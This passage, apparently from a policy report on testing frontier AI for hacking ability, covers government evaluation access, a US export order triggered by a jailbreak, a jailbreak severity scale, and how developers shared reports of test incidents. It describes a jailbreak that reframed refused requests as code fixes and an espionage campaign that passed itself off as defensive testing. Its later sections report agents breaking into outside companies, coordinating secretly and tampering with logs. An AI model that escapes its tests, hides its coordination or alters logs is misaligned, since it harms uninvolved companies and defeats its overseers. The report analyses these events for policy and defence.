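The gap lasted only seventeen days, and AISI was still finishing the security work that followed its own incident during the first week. The episode matters more as a precedent, because one request from the US government was enough to interrupt British testing and no British law prevented it. Any other government that relies on American developers' goodwill is in at least as weak a position. The main exception is the European Union, which has the legal power to evaluate models.

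The framework is unpublished, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. If none can, the American government's rules for early access do not protect AISI from another such request.

### Would two laboratories get the same score?

If countries are to rely on each other's tests, a model should score about the same in London as in Tokyo. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, works on this. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

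*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises that the network has published. The United States, Britain and Singapore ran a pilot in November 2024. A larger group tested models in several languages and on cybersecurity in February 2025. A third exercise, on AI agents, followed in July 2025 without the United States. The study found no later published exercise, so the network has not published a joint test of any model as capable as Mythos Preview.

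*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which had two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the other on hacking. Because agent testing was so new, the participants cared more about problems with the method than about how well the models did.

In Singapore's strand, two models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, acted as agents on 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, while others were innocent jobs that required the agent to read a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. The tools were simulated, so the agents' actions had no effect outside the test.

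Human reviewers and two other models acting as judges then marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. The participants calculated a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which the human and the model judge disagreed. This check is useful because a laboratory that scores thousands of runs can't have people read them all. Although France and South Korea also ran their own variations, Singapore ran the main tests for all participants, so the strand did not cleanly test whether two institutes working separately would agree.

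The hacking strand is more relevant to the problem. Seah and colleagues separately analyze variations in the prompt and bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers that agents attack. Either can change a score even when the model stays the same. If one laboratory explains that the target is a practice machine and another doesn't, the model may refuse only the second laboratory's request. If the target machine fails to start, the model scores zero on a task it might otherwise have completed easily.

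To compare scores, two institutes would need to use the same prompts, tools, machines and time limits, and run the tests enough times to separate a real difference from chance. The institutes' network finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, which should help. But the United States, home to most of the leading developers, now has a classified test that the other nine members presumably cannot repeat.

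### What testing can't do

Open-weight models are the largest gap in this testing. The White House told developers in August that the voluntary programme would not include them, Defense One reported. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that month that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice worldwide, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall them afterwards. CAISI has evaluated open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It can warn people about such models but cannot stop anyone from downloading them.

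The 30-day window also limits what testing can show. It may be long enough to run a fixed set of tests, but people often learn what a model can do only after months of using it with better tools and instructions. If the developer keeps training the model during the window, early results can be out of date by the end. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the first on the same network.

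Even a perfect score would not settle what should be done about a model. The NSA's threshold determines which models get extra scrutiny, but the order does not require anyone to stop once a model passes it. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on the market when AISI reported that the model had solved Zero Energy, which *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as the most difficult network the institute had built.

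There are decent reasons not to set a fixed score at which a model's release is blocked. A score measured without safeguards doesn't show how much risk the public version poses. A fixed threshold also goes out of date as defenders repair their systems. And if the test has too few runs, the threshold is unfair to models that score near it. If regulators blocked any model that succeeded in at least 5 of 10 runs, a model with a true success rate of 40% would be blocked by chance more than a third of the time. More runs would fix that last problem, but the first two need judgement. Developers currently make that judgement, sometimes with officials present.

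### Secret results or public ones

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Secrecy has advantages for testing. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. The NSA's tests may also draw on flaws or attack methods that it doesn't want to reveal. Detailed public results could show criminals which model is most worth stealing or jailbreaking. Companies would also share less if they expected their unreleased products to appear in a government report.

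These arguments are weaker for the framework, which consists of rules about access, confidentiality and the choice of partners. The order classifies the testing process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which gives little reason for withholding the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

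In a letter released in June, Ted Budd, a US senator friendly to the administration, accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI's reports had helped researchers outside government and had shown American businesses the security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

Publishing test results would also help developers trust each other's restraint, since rivals can't be reassured by a result that only the NSA and one company have seen. Defenders such as hospitals and software makers need the information too, and AISI's public estimates of how quickly models are improving give them some idea of how long they have to prepare. As far as anyone has reported, AISI has published these estimates without releasing any working exploits.

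The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the rules, the models it has covered and a rough description of what they can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluations, including the secret parts, because these centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings and don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

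By the proposal's own account, another assessor would take time and money, and with a window of at most 30 days, time could be harder to find than money. The centres also work for the defence agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be better placed to find technical errors than to challenge the NSA's priorities.

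## The US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government helped test Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut down both models for everyone. The order lasted 18 days.

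### From release to recall and back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but only a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. Outside testers, including AISI, then helped attack those safeguards for thousands of hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of hacking tasks, but Anthropic warned at launch that it could not rule out jailbreaks.

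On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem. The NSA replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, as *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported.

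Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused to do. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, wrote that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic was willing to work on fixing the jailbreak but not to withdraw Fable 5 first.

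Talks began in Washington the following Monday. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

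Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks dangerous requests or answers. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. If it blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did.

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement but set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

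### Why a foreign employee's access can be an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department regularly sends such letters to American firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States.

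Under the "deemed exports" rule, if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a work visa studies the design of a controlled chip in a California laboratory, the employer may need the same licence as if it had sent the design to Canada, because the engineer could take that knowledge home. Lutnick applied this rule to AI, and Anthropic's own foreign employees needed a licence too.

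The rule probably does not cover a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that someone who types a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

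The Commerce Department's best reply is probably that access to a model resembles a transfer of technology, because users can copy the model's abilities through distillation. Distillation means training a rival model on a huge number of another model's answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing it. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not count for more than the possibility of reconstructing source code.

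The department had a much stronger case for restricting foreign Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, because anyone who has the weights and the architecture has the model. Yet Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

The regulation Lutnick chose concerns military-intelligence users in a specific set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he used it to require a licence for users in Britain and Canada as well. He also relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether the department had followed that law's interagency and public-notice process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and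 that "is-informed" letters did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week later.

### The jailbreak and foreign spies

Officials gave two reasons for the order, and neither accounts for all of it.

| | Jailbreak | Foreign military intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the reason | Sacks, in public, and officials speaking to Anthropic | Lutnick, in the letter of 12 June |
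| The fear | Users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking | Military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use either model |
| What it leaves unexplained | The ban on Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use | The ban on users in allied countries |

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) described the letter's contents after seeing a copy. The fear of diversion predated the letter. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut it off without needing a threat.

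The two reasons fit together if a foreign intelligence service might use the jailbreak. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could break Fable 5's safeguards, America's adversaries could too. But a ban based on nationality doesn't fix a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as easily. The ban makes more sense as a way to force the withdrawal that officials had already requested by phone. If so, officials used the law on foreign access to deal with a product-safety problem for which they had no suitable law.

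### What Amazon's researchers got from the model

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper after Anthropic shared it with her, and she describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused, the researchers told the models to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test whether a patch works.

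A script that tests a patch can also be an exploit, because one way to test a patch is to attack the flaw and see whether the attack still succeeds. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, also said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

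The government has given only a partial answer. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. At the July hearing, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. But Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which is awkward for the government if Anthropic has described their view correctly.

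Still, the official's point about Mythos has some merit. Anthropic's comparison covers only what one technique got out of Fable 5, and a better technique might have got more. Anthropic itself says the model behind the safeguards is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Officials who saw researchers get past those safeguards within days could reasonably worry about the next attempt. The NSA's finding would support that worry if it meant that someone could remove the safeguards altogether, but the agency has not published its evidence. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

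### Allies lose access

The order cut off allied governments along with everyone else. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*).

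Britain asked for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for all countries together, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The EU also had to seek access from Washington, because Anthropic could no longer grant it. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the French AI developer.

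The French AI and Digital Council described the suspension as a "kill switch" that had become real. The council recalled that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an executive order by Trump. The 2026 order was unusual by comparison, because Venezuela was a target of American sanctions, while Britain and France are American allies.

Many defenders in allied countries did not get Mythos 5 back when the order ended. By 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only to some US organisations and was still negotiating with the government over access for its other partners. ENISA had been arranging access in early June but did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

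The damage to working relationships may have been smaller than the political reaction suggests. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* judged that trust between European and American cyber specialists remained strong after years of joint operations. It proposed a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they lead to another cutoff. It also argued that existing multilateral export control regimes, which decide by consensus and update their lists slowly, cannot keep up with AI.

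### Did the order protect anyone?

Security experts began to organise against the order over the weekend after the shutdown. Stamos drafted the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. More than 80 people had signed by Sunday 14 June, and nearly 150 by Tuesday. The signatories argued that the order took the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They also asked that any future regulation be based on scientific evaluations, go through a democratic rule-making process and give companies time to fix problems.

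The signatures are good evidence of what defenders need but weaker evidence about the jailbreak because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper.

The order prevented attackers from using undiscovered jailbreaks on Fable 5, because nobody could use the model at all. It may also have sped up work on the new classifier, though Anthropic could have trained that while the model stayed online. The order offered almost no protection against the technique that Amazon had found, because an attacker could get the same exploit demonstration from GPT-5.5, which stayed on the market, or from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover.

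The same fact weakens part of the defenders' complaint. If other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, defenders could use those models too. But they could not replace Mythos 5. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. That ability lets a bank or a power company find out how far an intruder could get. Approved US organisations lost it for two weeks, and many foreign partners lost it for longer. No public evidence suggests that any attacker also lost it.

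Two weeks without Mythos 5 probably did little harm to open-source software, because its maintainers already had far more reported flaws than they could fix. Organisations that own their code and can patch it quickly had more to lose. Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's security models remained available, so "disarmed" overstates the effect on either group. Still, the order seems to have hurt defenders more than attackers.

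Some of the harm will last longer. The stricter classifier still interrupts legitimate work. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported fears that developers will remove abilities defenders rely on if they expect to be punished for models that can find flaws. A developer that wants to avoid a shutdown has good reason to block any request that might embarrass it, even a request to repair code.

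The order's main security benefit may be the government's new leverage over developers. Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and agreed to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path in the executive order of 2 June. This threat can make developers more careful, but they can't learn from the case which abilities or jailbreaks would lead to another order, because the government shut down one company's model over a result that its competitors' models could reproduce.

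### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic responded to that uncertainty by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a voluntary standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Software companies have long used a similar standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to help decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. In early July, Anthropic published a first draft of the jailbreak standard, which rates each jailbreak on four measures.

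| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
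| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

The sum of the four scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may not lower the level, but they may raise it if the sum understates the danger, for instance when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

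By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on a shared scale. It was easy to find, since it began with an ordinary request to fix code, but it gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. An official who believed it opened the way to Mythos-level hacking would score it much higher. Using the same scale would not have settled the June dispute, but both sides would have seen that they disagreed about how much capability the technique added, and that they could test this on other models.

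The first measure also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have scored high at the time, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for a single known flaw but less reassuring for hacking ability in general. Each new model that can do something dangerous lowers the score of a jailbreak that lets another model do the same, so developers could all follow the standard while the help available to attackers kept growing.

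Someone would also have to apply a severity scale. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own deadlines and do not guarantee a fix. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, proposed that the government collect jailbreak reports in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly. CAISI and the NSA would also meet model providers monthly to compare how attacks and defences were developing. Officials would then have a procedure to follow the next time a company called about a jailbreak.

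*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style framework that grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easily someone can deploy them. The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Because OpenAI helped found the forum, the proposal could reach beyond the companies that Anthropic named in June. But it is still an industry proposal and does not limit Lutnick's right to bring back the licence requirement.

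## Sharing information about attacks and escaped AI agents

A severity rating for jailbreaks helps only if someone reports the jailbreak to people who can act on it. In June, Amazon called administration officials about its findings on Fable 5, and the government's response shut down two of Anthropic's models. Both companies had already been part of an agreement to exchange such findings privately for more than a year. A month later, developers began to disclose that their models had broken into outside companies during tests. The warning that most clearly affected another developer was a public blog post.

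### What developers can share and why they hesitate

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, usually voluntary, and runs in several directions. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set definition. The Forum argues that near misses should be handled through information sharing, because a duty to report every odd result would make serious incidents harder to spot. At least five kinds of information about AI-enabled hacking could be shared or reported.

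| Information | Who can use it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' accounts | Other developers, hosting companies, police | Look for the same customer and close the account |
| Attack patterns, including technical traces | Possible victims, security firms | Search their own records for the same activity |
| Jailbreaks | Other developers | Try them on their own models and block them |
| Vulnerabilities | The software's maker | Write a patch |
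| Test failures | Other developers, testing firms | Check their own tests for the same fault |

Companies have reasons to keep most of this information to themselves. Competition law limits what rivals may discuss and agree on. Two developers that compare jailbreaks are probably safe, but if they also discuss release dates or agree to turn away the same customers, a regulator could suspect collusion. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, who directs the Forum, asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export-control law. Sending a detailed account of an exploit abroad can raise the licensing questions that troubled security researchers under Wassenaar. Meserole also wanted to know when information that a company volunteers to a government agency could become public.

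A frank report can also become evidence in court. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in can quote the company's own account of what went wrong. Privacy is another obstacle, since records of an attack often contain stolen passwords, the victim's files, and sometimes the conversations of customers who did nothing wrong. The first company to admit a failure also attracts all the attention. For nine days in July, OpenAI was the only developer whose models were publicly known to have broken into another company.

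The Forum adds that lawmakers could accidentally discourage companies from telling each other about near misses if doing so triggers a duty to tell a regulator.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed their agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that they can exchange:

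- vulnerabilities and other flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to get into frontier models or manipulate them;
- "capabilities of concern", such as offensive hacking, help with chemical or biological weapons, and the ability of models to act on their own.

A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. If a rival shares a jailbreak, for example, the company can use it to improve its filters, design a test or repair its own systems. This restriction makes sharing less risky for the rival, because a competitor can't freely turn the finding into a product or a sales pitch.

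The categories are better suited to protecting models than to protecting the people attackers use models against. If a spy gets an AI model to break into a chemical company, other developers can learn of the jailbreak and block it. But the chemical company isn't a member, so somebody has to tell it about the attack through a separate channel.

The agreement is also voluntary. The Forum's public descriptions of it mention no duty to share information and no penalty for withholding it, so a member could apparently keep an embarrassing discovery to itself without violating the agreement.

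Little has been published about how companies have used the agreement. Before it existed, the Forum tested the idea by briefing other companies' researchers when Anthropic published jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged material in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests. By May, the Forum was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". None of these accounts identifies an attack that the exchange stopped, or a company that changed a particular safeguard because of it. Rivals need some secrecy to share information at all, but it leaves outsiders to take the improvements on trust.

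In the most specific example of information sharing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were pooling methods for detecting Chinese attempts to distil their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a commentary that credits Bloomberg. This matters for hacking because, as Meserole told Congress, a distilled copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. But copying also costs the three companies money, so they would have had good reason to cooperate against it even if none of them cared about cyberattacks. The example therefore provides little evidence about whether a member would report its own failure.

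Membership also limits the exchange. xAI is not a member, and neither is Moonshot or any other Chinese developer, so a warning to or from China would need another route, such as the incident channel that the US and Chinese governments have discussed. The Forum plans to invite other frontier developers into the exchange and is exploring ways to share information with governments. Members already have their own channels to the US government, including through CAISI.

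### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers got the model to do the work by presenting it as defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

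That percentage measures how much of the labour the attackers automated, not how much of the skill came from the model. The attackers still made the most important decisions themselves. They also had to check Claude's output, because it exaggerated some findings and reported passwords that did not work.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public in November, about two months after detection. The delay had some justification, because the organisations under attack needed the warning first and a public report during the investigation could have tipped off the attackers. Rankiteo's *Anthropic Breach Incident Score* also reports that Anthropic notified victims and shared intelligence with authorities, and describes independent confirmation of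 the Chinese link as still pending.

Security researchers were less happy with what Anthropic published. mbgsec (2025), a security blog, complained: "No IOCs. No code snippets. No network captures." IOCs, or indicators of compromise, are traces an intruder leaves, such as internet addresses, file fingerprints and account names. Without these details, companies that Anthropic had not contacted had nothing to search for in their own records, and outside analysts could not check Anthropic's attribution. The same critic thought the report gave a capable hacker enough detail to copy the method.

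The complaint about indicators is fair, since threat reports commonly include them and Anthropic could easily have added them. They might have helped less than usual, because the attackers relied heavily on open-source tools that many other people use, and hackers can change internet addresses quickly. Anthropic may also have given better data to the authorities in private. But there is no public record of another developer closing a related account or a named victim expelling an intruder because of the warning. The only documented results are that Anthropic banned accounts and notified organisations.

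### The break-ins during tests

During hacking tests in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked companies that had nothing to do with the tests and entered their systems.

| Developer | Event | Detection by the developer | Public disclosure | Whom the developer notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; the maker of flawed software; owners of other affected services |
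| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Its testing partner and the affected organisations from 27 July; a public software registry |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September | All affected parties |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear |
| Google | May | Unclear | About 18 September | Unclear |

Hugging Face knew about the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and that the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

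The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing technical traces. OpenAI's security staff had found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that OpenAI's agents had left on an outside service. When they called Hugging Face, it confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI machine. Mbgsec had found this kind of detail lacking in Anthropic's espionage report. Here, it settled within a day a question that Hugging Face's public description had left open.

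OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. By its own account, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know that agents had been exchanging messages through an improvised channel, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Better sharing between companies would not have solved this problem, because the important information had not reached the right people within OpenAI.

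METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used the improvised channel between 7 and 13 July, and that some tried to tamper with logs. But OpenAI chose those dates as the scope of the incident, which excludes the warnings of May and June, so the account of who missed which warnings is mainly OpenAI's own.

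Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious, a model obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a real company's database. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed anything, and they might never have found out if Anthropic hadn't searched its records.

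Anthropic found its fourth case, an intrusion from January, while collecting records for an outside review by METR. The intrusion was in a set of records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. It also gave METR better terms than OpenAI did. METR's investigation runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

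Meta and Google disclosed much less. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, which it did not name. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a configuration error. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

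Google's case became public through the press. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the details after The Wall Street Journal described how Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May. Gemini reportedly took no information from them. By then, Google was one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

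### Speed against accuracy

Companies that publish quickly can also make mistakes, as Anthropic did in its first report. On 30 July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. Six weeks later, after experiments on the recorded runs, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted good evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It acknowledged that its first report had trusted Claude's account of its own beliefs too much.

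The Forum had warned in May that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. To avoid this, a first notice can give the dates, the affected systems and the traces to look for, and leave the explanation for a later report. Anthropic's early notice was useful to the victims even though its diagnosis was wrong.

OpenAI followed roughly this order, publishing preliminary findings on 21 July and adding details a week later (OpenAI, 2026). Critics wanted more, including Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who asked for a fuller account "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure, along with a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident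 and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Five weeks is reasonable for a complicated investigation, but a company running a similar test in the meantime had only the preliminary findings to work from.

### The delays and the law

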